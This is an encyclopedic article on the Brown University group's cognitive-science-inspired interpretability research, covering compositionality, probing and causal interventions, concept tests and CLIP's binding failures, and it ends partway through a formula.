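# Cognitive-science-inspired interpretability at Brown University

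## Brown's research programme and the debate it took up

Artificial neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, are programs that learn from examples. A programmer chooses a network's general structure, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it, often millions or billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes the rules the network follows, so nobody knows at first how it reaches its answers. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out. At Brown University, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick and her colleagues approach interpretability with questions from cognitive science and philosophy. Their main question is whether a network that has only seen examples learns to represent a problem in separate parts that it can recombine, as many cognitive scientists believe people do.

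Michael Lepori, a doctoral student in the group, used a blue circle to explain the question in an interview for the Carney Institute for Brain Science's *Community Spotlight*. According to one theory of human thought, a person identifies the colour blue and the shape circle and combines them. A network receives only a grid of numbers representing pixels. It might extract colour and shape separately and then combine them, or it might go from pixels to "blue circle" in one step, without representing blue or circle on its own. Both kinds of network will label a blue circle correctly, so a researcher can't tell them apart from the label alone.

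In Quanta Magazine's *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?*, Pavlick described the group's aim: "I want to find concepts in the model." She added that any structure found inside the network has to play a causal role, responding to certain inputs and leading to certain outputs and not others. This condition shapes most of the experiments. On the podcast Brain Inspired, in *BI 163 Ellie Pavlick*, she said researchers could not yet answer whether language models are human-like because they knew so little about the mechanisms inside them.

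### The 1988 challenge

Psychologists and philosophers had argued about networks and the mind for decades before the Brown group formed. In the 1980s the connectionists proposed networks of simple interconnected units as models of thought. The older, "classical" school held that thinking consists of operations on symbols, which combine into larger expressions much as words combine into sentences. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn defended the classical view in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* with an argument from systematicity, the property that being able to think one thought brings the ability to think related ones. Any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had only memorised a phrase book might understand one and not the other, since a person can learn any page without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued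 that the natural explanation is that the two sentences, and the thoughts behind them, consist of the same parts. A connectionist network does not guarantee systematicity, because it can have a unit that represents one thought without having units that represent related thoughts. They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level psychology describes, although the brain might still use a network to implement a symbol system.

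*Systematicity redux*, a later philosophical article, presents the challenge as a dilemma. If networks cannot explain systematicity, they fail as a theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing a "language of thought", they offer no alternative to the classical theory. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, rejected the premise that the presence or absence of structured representations divided the two schools, because connectionists had made numerous attempts to build such representations into networks.

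For a long time, experimental results gave the classical side some support. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) recount in *Break It Down* that most tests of whether networks can handle new combinations of familiar parts came out negative, and that this apparent failure was used to argue for adding explicit symbolic machinery to AI systems. Networks without such machinery then succeeded at harder and harder tasks, which raised the possibility that they had learned something like it in training. If they had, it would show that ordinary training can produce recombinable parts that nobody designed. This would not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, who allowed that a network can implement symbols and whose argument does not rule out such a result. Researchers still dispute whether to describe such networks in terms of symbols at all, in work such as *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*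 (2025).

### The people and the money

Pavlick leads the Language Understanding and Representation (LUNAR) Lab. She took her doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 2017 and holds posts in computer science, linguistics, and cognitive and psychological sciences, according to her profile at Brown's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign. In the *Community Spotlight* (2024) of Brown's Carney Institute for Brain Science, she described moving from computer science through linguistics and cognitive science towards neuroscience, and named Michael Frank and Thomas Serre as her main collaborators at the institute. Serre studies vision in brains and machines. Frank directs the institute's Center for Computational Brain Science and builds models of learning and memory. Another collaborator, Carsten Eickhoff, came from information retrieval, the study of search.

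Three of Pavlick's first students, Aaron Traylor, Albert Webson and Roma Patel, were already in the lab when The Brown Daily Herald (2018) wrote about her arrival. Patel later studied grounding, the link between a word and what it refers to outside language, and Traylor compared networks with human working memory. Charles Lovering designed tests for concepts. Lepori, whom Serre and Pavlick advise jointly, looks for separable parts inside networks. Jack Merullo traced mechanisms in language models with Eickhoff and Pavlick, and Apoorv Khandelwal has worked on how systems break a task into steps. Jacob Russin, who led the comparisons with human learning, holds a joint appointment in Frank's and Pavlick's laboratories.

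Much of the money has come from US defence and intelligence agencies. *Ellie Pavlick's Work With Language Acquisition And Information Retrieval* (Brown CS, 2020) describes two early grants. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity gave $6 million, then the computer science department's largest grant, to improve search across languages. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded a project to teach a computer words in virtual reality, modelled roughly on how adults talk to toddlers. The Office of Naval Research funded the 2023 study by Lepori, Serre and Pavlick. It also supported Frank's part in the work with Russin, while the National Institutes of Health supported Pavlick's and Russin's parts.

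DARPA provided further funding in 2024 by giving Pavlick a Young Faculty Award, which supports early-career researchers. In *Ellie Pavlick Receives DARPA's Young Faculty Award For Work On Interpretability* (Brown CS, 2024), she said that most methods for changing a model's behaviour treat the model as a black box, whereas her project aims to audit and control models by inspecting and editing their parameters directly. In the disclosures for a March 2024 talk, *Large Language Models as Cognitive Models*, she listed Google among her research funders and herself as a current employee of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. By 2025 she was declaring a paid consultancy for Google. Since July 2025 she has also headed a separate institute on AI assistants for mental and behavioural health, for which the National Science Foundation granted 20 million dollars over five years (Brown University,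 2025).

### Networks and the tools for opening them

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that scales the signal passing along it. A unit adds up the scaled signals it receives and sends on a number, its activation, that depends on the sum. Training changes the weights. Afterwards they normally stay fixed, and each new input produces a new set of activations.

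Current language models are almost all transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and keeps a running vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for every token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes an update and adds the update back in:

*vector after the layer = vector before it + output of the attention heads + output of the feedforward block*

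Attention heads carry information from one position to another. To complete "The capital of Poland is", the model needs information from the word "Poland" at the last position, and only attention heads can bring it there. The feedforward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

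A vector can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Adding a fixed vector shifts any point in the same direction, and many researchers suspect that networks encode properties and operations as directions in this space. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found an example in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. When models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters had to name capital cities, a key step was a single vector addition, typically performed by the feedforward blocks. The vector that led from France to Paris also led from Poland to Warsaw. The mechanism appeared only when the model had to recall a fact from its training, not when the answer was in the prompt.

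Researchers have several ways of connecting such internal activity with behaviour, and some support stronger inferences than others. One is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the network's recorded activations on many inputs. Training the probe does not change the network. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it.

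Causal interventions address that gap. In an ablation, the researcher removes part of the network, or sets it to zero, and measures what the network can no longer do. A general drop in performance means little, since removing almost any large part of a network will damage it. A selective loss is more informative, because if the network loses one ability and keeps another, the missing part mattered especially for the lost one. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Poland is" and overwrites one activation, at one layer and position, with the saved one. If the answer changes from Warsaw to Paris, that spot carried information about which country the sentence concerns. The researcher can repeat the swap across the network to look for the circuit, the set of components and connections that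 carries out the behaviour.

An intervention can also turn a component up or down. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. They identified some attention heads that promoted the memorised answer and others that promoted the one in the prompt. Scaling a single head made the model give the prompt's answer up to 88% of the time. This is good evidence that the head helps determine which of the two answers the model gives, though it does not by itself explain how the head came to have that effect.

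A language model can pick up a task from its prompt. After "strawberry → red, banana → yellow", it will often complete "plum →" with "purple". This is in-context learning, which takes place entirely in the model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged. In *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) contrast it with in-weight learning, the slow adjustment of weights in response to errors.

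### From probes to comparisons with people

The work that led to the Brown programme began at Google. Tenney, Das and Pavlick were all at Google Research, and Pavlick was also at Brown, when they published *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019). They examined BERT, a transformer that Google had trained mainly to fill in missing words. Older language software worked in stages. It labelled parts of speech, parsed the grammar, identified names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and then decided which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). Tenney and colleagues asked whether BERT, which was not designed to work in stages, had learned a similar order.

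They froze BERT's weights and trained probes on eight labelling tasks. A probe received only the vectors for the words in question, so anything it learned about the rest of the sentence had to come through BERT. They then located each task in the network in two ways. For the mixing weights, the probe received a weighted average of all the layers and learned for itself how much weight *s* to put on each layer *ℓ*. The sum of *ℓ* × *s(ℓ)* over all layers gives a centre of gravity, and a high value means that the probe drew mostly on late layers. For the cumulative score, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the gain from each added layer:

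*Δ(ℓ) = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ−1*

Averaging the layer numbers in proportion to these gains gives, roughly, the layer at which the probe first gets an example right.

In the 24-layer version of BERT, both measures put parts of speech earliest, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. A 12-layer version showed the same general order. Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over most of the network. Entity labelling fitted this order less neatly, since the probes solved many cases at the first layer and others only much later. The two measures also disagreed about depth, with the largest gains in layers 1 to 7 but the mixing weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed this to easy examples that a probe can guess from shallow statistics.

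This order held on average, but individual sentences could depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes at early layers labelled "toronto" a city. In later layers, once the model had identified Toronto as the one getting "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, the sports team.

Tenney and colleagues warned that a probe's success does not show how the network uses the information, and that a probe's failure does not prove the information absent. Their results therefore show the order in which a classifier can extract these properties, but not that BERT computes each stage from the one before. Other researchers soon looked for different influences on this order in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (2021).

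At Brown, research focused for a while on behaviour. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned a theory of concepts that Fodor published in 1998 into a set of tests a network could pass or fail. In the same year, Webson and Pavlick's *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* tested models with more than 30 hand-written instructions for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models learned just as fast from many irrelevant or misleading instructions as from good ones, so a high score was poor evidence that they had used the instruction's meaning. A year later, Webson, Alyssa Loo, Qinan Yu and Pavlick gave such instructions to people. The people also ignored irrelevant instructions and did well, which removed one supposed difference between humans and models. Unlike the models, however, they followed misleading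 instructions faithfully.

Behaviour alone could not show how the networks worked internally, so from 2023 the group mainly studied their internals. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick used masks, which switch individual weights on or off, to look for separable parts in trained networks, and Lepori released the software as a toolkit, NeuroSurgeon. From 2023 to 2024, Merullo and his co-authors traced mechanisms in language models that other organisations had already trained, such as GPT-2 and Pythia. Those models are small compared with the ones in use in 2026, and the group's findings are established only for the networks it studied.

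The comparison with people then moved from instructions to learning. In a 2025 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank gave networks versions of tasks from earlier experiments on people and checked whether the same conditions helped or hindered the networks' learning. In Brown University's *Researchers uncover similarities between human and AI learning* (2025), Russin said the results help explain why a person seems to learn by rules in some circumstances and incrementally in others. In a separate commentary, Russin, McGrath and colleagues related this line of work to the old dispute by considering whether meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks so that it can learn new ones from a few examples, finally lets neural networks explain compositionality.

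## What it takes to be compositional

Researchers use "compositional" in several senses, and a network can trivially satisfy one while failing another. In a workshop talk, *No One Metric is Enough!*, Pavlick (2022) arranged the main definitions from lenient to strict.

### From lenient to strict

The lenient definition is a principle that linguists often credit to the logician Gottlob Frege. The meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and on the way they combine. Put as an equation, if *F* is a grammatical rule that joins expressions *a* and *b*, and *m* gives the meaning of an expression, then some operation *G* on meanings must satisfy

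*m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b))*

Neural networks meet this condition by construction. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and computes its state after each word from that word's vector and its own previous state, so its final state is a function of the words and their order. Pavlick saw no interesting debate about whether networks meet the condition. The principle also excludes little outside neural networks. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues warn in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) that it becomes trivial without an accompanying theory of syntax and meaning. If *G* may be any function, a lookup table with an entry for each pair of meanings will usually satisfy the principle.

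Pavlick based the strict definition on Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that related sentences must consist of the same parts. As *Symbols and grounding in large language models* (Pavlick, 2023) explains, a system that works out the meanings of "Jo loves Sam" and "Sam loves Jo" must use the same representations of Jo, Sam, loving and the two roles in both cases, and the same functions for combining them. A network that stored each sentence as an unrelated pattern would meet the lenient definition but not the strict one.

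Pavlick's liberal version of the strict definition allows continuous representations, influence from context and memorised idioms, as long as the system can represent this kind of structure somewhere. She did not assume that human-level language needs such structure. She chose the definition because the answer was not obvious, and because people who do mathematics or write code must reason in something like this way at least sometimes.

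Systematicity can also describe behaviour alone. A system behaves systematically if, after learning some combinations, it can handle others that use the same parts. Productivity is the ability to produce and understand an unlimited number of expressions with limited means, and experimenters usually test it with inputs longer than any in training. In 1994 Hadley distinguished three levels of systematic behaviour. A weakly systematic learner can process "Mary loves John" if each word appeared in the same grammatical position in training. Quasi-systematicity extends this ability to clauses inside other clauses. A strongly systematic learner can also handle a word in a new position, such as a noun that appeared only as a subject in training and is now an object.

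### Why a test score cannot settle the matter

The strict definition concerns a model's representations, but generalisation tests measure its outputs. In a typical test, researchers might train a model on blue squares and red circles, then show it a blue circle. Pavlick called success on such tests "neither necessary nor sufficient" for compositionality.

A model without separate parts can succeed on an apparently new combination for several reasons. The training sets of large models are too big to inspect fully, so the blue circle may have been in the training data. If nearly everything in training was a circle, a model could read off the colour and always add "circle". It is also unclear what "new" means for a network that represents things as points in a space. The blue circle may fall between the red circle and the blue square, close enough to familiar points for the network to get it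 right. But as Pavlick put it, "in between" is not the same as "composed of", so this success would not show that the network had combined separate parts.

A compositional model can also fail. It may have separate parts for colour and shape and simply see badly, or it may have strong expectations. Suppose that a classifier judges colour and shape separately, and weighs the evidence for each against how common that colour or shape has been, using Bayes' rule. It has met nineteen red objects for every blue one. It now receives a murky picture of a blue circle, whose pixels are four times as probable if the object is blue as if it is red. The odds of red against blue are

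*19/1 × 1/4 = 19/4*

and the probability of red is 19/23, or about 83%. The classifier answers "red circle" and fails the test, although it used separate, reusable parts throughout. If red and blue had been equally common, the same picture would have led it to answer "blue" with 80% confidence.

Passing or failing these tests therefore does not prove whether a system has compositional structure. The results are still evidence, because a compositional system will usually pass more of the tests than one that memorises. But if a defender of compositionality can blame every error on poor perception or strong expectations, no result will ever count against it, so researchers have to say in advance which errors a compositional system should make.

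### The failures on SCAN

The best-known failures came from SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A network has to translate each command, written with a vocabulary of 13 words, into a series of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes two left turns, a jump and three walks. Recurrent networks scored almost perfectly when Lake and Baroni divided the commands at random between training and testing. They did very poorly when the test commands needed longer action sequences than any in training, and when the networks had learned "jump" only as a single word and then had to carry out longer commands containing it.

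Lake and Baroni concluded that the networks could not compose systematically, which probably contributed to their need for enormous training sets. A person who learns the made-up adjective "daxy", by contrast, can use it at once in any number of sentences. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributed the networks' failure to memorised patterns that held in the training data, where "jump" occurred only on its own. Bastings and colleagues argued in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation, so even a high score would have proved little. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), a different network design, the convolutional network, did better on SCAN, but its errors followed no pattern, which suggested that it had not fully mastered any of the rules.

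COGS, a later benchmark in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas, shows how much a failure can depend on a test's format. In 2023 Wu and colleagues removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and made other changes that preserved their meaning. Vegner and colleagues report that the same models then did much better on unfamiliar sentence structures, so the original scores had partly measured how well the models handled the notation. The SCAN results are now dated, since networks trained with newer methods, including meta-learning, have passed some of these tests.

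### BERT and the agreement rule

In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) specified the expected errors in advance. They studied subject-verb agreement in English, the rule that a singular subject takes a singular verb and a plural subject takes a plural verb. They trained their own copies of BERT on Wikipedia, so they knew how often each word appeared in the training data and could change that data.

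An ideal rule-follower would classify the subject and the verb as singular or plural and match them, however rare the words were. A pure memoriser would rely on which words had occurred together and would have to guess at new pairs. Wei and colleagues also proposed a learner between these two, which has the right rule but sometimes misclassifies a word. It would make agreement errors only when it misclassified the subject or the verb.

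BERT had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a missing verb, both in sentences from Wikipedia and in grammatical nonsense such as "The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect", where the subject is the only clue to the right form. On the nonsense sentences, its error rate was 15.6% when the subject and verb had occurred together in training and 17.6% when they had not. On the Wikipedia sentences, the rates were 3.3% and 8.8%. If BERT had only memorised word pairs, it would have got half of the new pairs wrong, so it had learned something more general.

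BERT's accuracy depended heavily on how often verb forms appeared in its training data, though. In the nonsense sentences, its error rate was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the other form in training, and 62.5% when the other form was at least 16 times as common. Common forms also tend to be more common than their alternatives, so these error rates don't separate the effects of absolute and relative frequency. To do that, Wei and colleagues removed all sentences containing any of 60 verbs from the training data, put back controlled numbers of them and trained new models. Both kinds of frequency affected the models' choices. When singular and plural forms were equally common, errors fell steadily as each form's count rose from 1 to 10,000. When the correct form's count stayed fixed, errors rose as the other form became more common.

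Two probes then tested the compromise hypothesis. One predicted from BERT's activations whether the sentence needed a singular or plural verb, and the other predicted the number of the actual verb. For rare verbs, the probes' combined error was close to BERT's error rate, as expected under the hypothesis. BERT's errors came mostly from failing to identify whether the rare form was singular or plural.

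For verbs with one dominant form, the prediction failed. The second probe could identify the verb's number equally well regardless of how common the other form was, yet BERT still tended to choose the more common form. This resembles the classifier that labels a blue circle "red" because red is so common. But the experiment could not show whether BERT had the rule and a bias toward the common form overrode it, or whether BERT had no rule for such cases. The blue-circle argument shows that the first explanation is possible, but choosing between them requires a different kind of evidence.

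### Information that a model has but does not use

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) investigated a similar gap in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. After fine-tuning (further training on a specific task), BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences share all their words. Yet earlier probes had recovered who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with more than 90% accuracy. Lovering and colleagues wanted to know why a model would use the weaker clue when the better one was available.

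They proposed that two things determine the choice. One is how much evidence against the weaker clue, or shortcut, the training data contain. The other is how easily a classifier can extract each feature from the model's representations. They measured this as the minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the representations. A classifier learns an easily extracted feature quickly, which makes the description short. They then compared the two features:

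*relative extractability = MDL(shortcut) / MDL(reliable feature)*

A high value means that the reliable feature is comparatively easy to extract.

In an artificial task, small networks classified sequences of ten numbers, and the shortcut was the presence of a 2. When the reliable feature was the presence of a 1, which was equally easy to detect, the networks ignored the shortcut when only 0.1% of the training examples contradicted it. When the reliable feature was that the first and last numbers matched, its description length was about a thousand times that of the shortcut, and the networks failed to use it even when a large part of the training data contradicted the shortcut.

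The team repeated the experiment with pretrained models and 20 pairs of features from English grammar, and recorded how many counterexamples each model needed before it judged sentences almost perfectly. The easier the reliable feature was to extract, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another transformer from Google, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Models used the reliable feature when it was easier to extract than the shortcut, even if the training data did not favor it over the shortcut.

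Lovering and colleagues cautioned that they had not shown that extractability was the cause. Other work fits their account. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) found that pretraining can give a model a preference for grammatical features over superficial ones, but only with abundant data. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the idea to training by reward.

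### Competence, performance and their critics

Cognitive scientists have long separated competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what a person or animal does on a particular occasion. Vegner and colleagues give examples of how performance can be a misleading guide to competence. A child who fails a test of understanding that hidden objects continue to exist may just be distracted. Some animals passed tests of "same" and "different" by responding to how varied a set of items was, without comparing the items.

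Pavlick applied the distinction to language models. She argued that until researchers can describe a model's internal representations and processes, its successes and failures reveal little about whether it could be a model of human language. She accepted that this holds models to a higher standard than people, whose brains nobody can inspect in such detail. She thought this was right, because a black box that predicts behaviour does little to explain it, and because the standard applies equally to people who deny any resemblance. She deliberately argued for what she took to be the minority view, that ordinary training can produce symbolic structure, but conceded that nobody had yet found the mechanisms for logical inference or for variable binding, the linking of a role to whatever fills it. In another work, *Implementing Symbols and Rules with Neural Networks*, she treated symbolic reasoning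 as a matter of what a system computes, so a network functionally equivalent to a symbolic reasoner could count as one.

A critic can reply that structure with no effect on behaviour explains very little. Fodor and Pylyshyn proposed structured representations to explain systematic understanding, but the structure doesn't explain it if a network can have that structure and still behave unsystematically. Vegner and colleagues describe such a case from Kobayashi and colleagues (2024). A transformer encoded a task's hidden variables, which a probe could read, but the model did not use them on unfamiliar combinations and failed. It succeeded only after the researchers added a second network that received those variables directly.

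Pavlick requires that the structure play a causal role, since symbol-like patterns without one could be by-products. A model can meet this condition and still make mistakes. The group later applied the condition in its test for structural compositionality, which looks for subroutines in separable parts of a network's weights.

McCurdy and colleagues (2024) surveyed researchers who work on compositionality and found them divided on how much weight behavioural tests deserve. The survey defined compositional behaviour as a model's tendency to answer a complex input correctly when it answers the component parts correctly. Vegner and colleagues object that this definition leaves out what the model was trained on, which is needed to tell whether it has combined familiar parts in a new way.

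Vegner and colleagues share Pavlick's view that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge concerns representations, but they give behaviour a larger role. A researcher must first check which of Hadley's levels of systematicity a test requires. Many image tests with coloured shapes require only weak systematicity, because colour always fills a shape and never appears in a new role, such as the shape's outline. If a model passes a sufficiently demanding test, Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory predicts that it contains structured representations, which a researcher can look for. A model that passed without them would answer the 1988 challenge, which Vegner and colleagues say would be a theoretical breakthrough.

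Pavlick has since moved away from sorting systems into compositional and associative ones. In the abstract of the keynote lecture *What came first, the sum or the parts?*, Pavlick (2025) described symbolic compositionality as a special case that emerges from a more general associative mechanism but differs from it in kind. BERT's mixed results on agreement would fit that description, since it follows a general rule for most verbs but is biased towards the more common form for others.

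## What it takes to have a concept

A compositional system needs parts to combine, and in most theories of thought those parts are concepts. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what a concept is, so researchers have to choose a definition before looking for concepts in a network. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) uses the definition from Fodor's 1998 book.

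In Fodor's theory a concept is a symbol in the mind, and complex concepts contain simpler ones. The concept "brown cow" has "brown" and "cow" as constituents and gets its meaning from theirs. Fodor set five conditions:

- Concepts are mental particulars that work as causes and effects in the mind.
- They apply to things in the world.
- They are constituents of thoughts and of one another, and a whole inherits its content from its constituents.
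- People learn many of them.
- They are public, in that two people who share a concept have the same type of symbol and not merely similar ones.

### Four tests for one theory

Lovering and Pavlick interpreted these conditions as claims about what a system does and turned them into unit tests, which in software engineering each check one required behaviour. They dropped the condition about learning, since few people doubt that networks learn. The conditions about the world and about shared concepts became a test of groundedness, the condition about constituents became tests of reusability and modularity, and the condition about causes became a test of causal role.

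The task used simple drawings in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax". Each class combined a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and an outline (clean or fuzzy). A dax consisted of ovals with clean outlines in a horizontal layout, so "dax" was a complex concept made up of simple ones such as "oval".

Five networks turned each drawing into a vector. Three had learned from other images beforehand: a residual network (a deep convolutional design) trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, and two versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. The other two, a residual network and a smaller convolutional network, learned only from the drawings. A linear classifier then read the class name off the vector, and linear probes read off the simple concepts. To delete a concept such as layout, Lovering and Pavlick found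 a direction *w*, of length one, along which a probe could separate the layouts, and flattened every vector *v* along it. For a single direction the calculation is

*v′ = v − (v · w) w*

**Groundedness** requires a system to label things by the visible features that an ideal human observer would use. The researchers rendered drawings that matched in size, position and other details and differed only in a defining property. The networks labelled about 98% correctly. Real people did worse: the majority answer of 150 online participants was right 63% of the time, partly because fuzzy edges were hard to see. In a harder version, each class had its own usual colour in training. Even when 99% of daxes were red, the pretrained networks labelled about 75% of drawings correctly once colour no longer helped, against 5.6% for guessing. (Whether a model that has only read text can meet a test of this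 kind is a separate dispute.)

**Reusability** requires one detector for "vertical" to work whatever else is in the drawing. A probe learned to recognise layouts from three classes that differed only in layout, and was then tested on classes with other shapes and outlines. Accuracy was around 75% and rose when the probes were trained on more varied classes.

**Modularity** requires that deleting one constituent leave the others intact. When the researchers deleted layout, probes for layout mostly fell to about chance, while probes for shape and outline mostly stayed above 75%, their pass mark. When the probes were trained on few classes, the deletion sometimes damaged the other concepts too.

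**Causal role** requires the class name to depend on the constituents. If a network works out "dax" from "oval", "horizontal" and "clean", deleting the directions that encode layout should leave it unable to tell a dax from a class that differs only in layout. All five networks failed this test. After the deletion, the classifier still got the layout right far more often than chance, and deleting further directions damaged every concept at once.

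Lovering and Pavlick nevertheless left the question of causality open, because a failure could come from the network or from the deletion method. Their method removed only linear information, and only from the network's final output. The classifier may have relied on a second trace of the layout that the probe had not used, or the network may represent "dax" as a symbol of its own, alongside "oval" and "horizontal".

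The group looked for evidence that the networks represented the parts first and built the whole from them. The networks did recognise the simple concepts in earlier layers than the classes, and the accuracy of the class labels was close to what the probes' combined answers predicted. But until the last layer, the class labels and the combined answers made different mistakes on individual drawings. This was inconclusive, since two classifiers that are both guessing will also disagree. Settling the question would require a causal intervention at the stage where the network combines the parts, and the group's later experiments came closer to this.

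### Named parts in photographs

Yun, Bhalla and colleagues (2022), in *Do Vision-Language Pretrained Models Learn Composable Primitive Concepts?*, found a similar gap with real photographs and ordinary words. They tested CLIP, ViLT and ALBEF, three models that connect images and text. For photographs of 200 bird species, each model scored how well a picture fitted descriptions such as "a photo of bird whose bill shape is needle". A linear classifier then learned to name the species from these scores.

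Next they replaced the model's scores with the correct attributes from human annotators. If the classifier had learned that a red-winged blackbird is a black bird with red on its wings, correct attributes should have suited it well. They measured the shortfall as

*gap = accuracy of a classifier trained on correct attributes − accuracy of the classifier trained on the model's scores*

with both classifiers receiving correct attributes at test time. CLIP's scores had allowed the classifier to name 52.6% of the birds. With correct attributes it named 8.0%, against 98.0% for the classifier trained on them, a gap of 90 points. Some of the drop may reflect a change of scale, since the classifier had learned from graded scores and now received zeros and ones. Its weights were also wrong, however. Only 37.6% of the largest weights fell on attributes that the species really has, and for no species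 were they all right.

The result was milder for a dataset of objects in different states, such as "ripe apple". Correct attributes improved CLIP's performance but left it far below that of the classifier trained on them. When Yun and colleagues replaced the named descriptions with a random transformation of CLIP's image vector on this dataset, the classifier did almost as well. The named concepts therefore added little to the useful information, which came mainly from the image vector.

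### Which colour goes with which shape

In the drawings, a list of properties was enough to identify the class. With two objects, such a list becomes ambiguous. For example, "red, blue, cube, sphere" fits both a red cube beside a blue sphere and a blue cube beside a red sphere. Cognitive scientists call the task of assigning each property to the right object the binding problem. Anne Treisman proposed that people solve it by attending to one location at a time and joining the features they find there. Without attention, they are prone to "illusory conjunctions", in which the colour of one object seems to belong to another. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) applies this account to current models, which process all parts of an image in parallel and so may make the same kind of error.

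Martha Lewis studied binding in CLIP during a visit to Pavlick's lab. CLIP encodes images and text separately, then picks the caption whose vector is closest in direction to the image's. For *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2024), Lewis, Nayak and colleagues rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours and gave the model five labels per image. For a picture of a red cube and a yellow sphere, the choices might be "red cube", the swapped labels "red sphere" and "yellow cube", and two random ones. Another dataset tested spatial relations, such as "cylinder left of cube". The models were scored on combinations that were not in the training set.

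The researchers also tried text models with compositional structure built in. One simply added the word vectors. Another, the role-filler model, attached each word to its grammatical role before adding:

*red cube = (red ⊛ adjective) + (cube ⊛ noun)*

where ⊛ is circular convolution, which mixes two vectors into one of the same length. The accuracies reported in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* are below. Guessing gives 20%.

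| Held-out combinations, % correct | One object | Two objects | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP as released | 92.4 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| CLIP after fine-tuning | 78.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Added word vectors | 85.2 | 21.4 | 25.5 |
| Role-filler vectors | 80.6 | 20.4 | 22.8 |

The 31.4% is close to what a model would score if it knew which colours and shapes were present but not which colour went with which shape. Such a model could usually rule out the random labels and would score about 33% by guessing among the remaining three. CLIP's errors fit this explanation, since 98% of them had one of the two words right. The 0% for relations is weaker evidence than it seems, because the held-out set contained only one arrangement, cylinders in front of cubes, and a fixed preference for the opposite description could produce the same score. On the 20 arrangements in the training set, CLIP as released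 scored 26.8%.

The additive models failed with two objects because they add a colour score and a shape score to get a label's score, if we ignore differences in vector length. In a picture of a red cube and a yellow sphere, the model should score "red cube" above "red sphere", which requires a higher score for "cube" than for "sphere". It should also score "yellow sphere" above "yellow cube", which requires the opposite, so it cannot get both right.

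Lewis and colleagues concluded that CLIP's representation of the visual world is poorly suited to composition, but later work revised this. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, confirmed that CLIP chose the right caption over a swapped one only 56% of the time on one set of rendered shapes, where guessing gives 50%. But a linear probe could read the colour of a particular object from the image vector with 96% accuracy, and from the text vector with 100%. Each encoder had therefore kept the information about which colour belonged to which object, and CLIP lost it when matching images to text.

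Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, traced the mismatch to how CLIP builds its object vectors. The vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object, which is why probes succeed. However, no simple rule gives an object's vector from its colour and shape, so the two encoders' vectors are unlikely to match for new combinations. Transformers that the team trained from scratch on enough combinations did generalise, and they had learned to multiply colour and shape information as well as add it.

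Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured binding in bits. If *O* is the list of which objects are present in a scene and *Z* is the model's representation, then

*binding information = H(O) − H(O | Z)*

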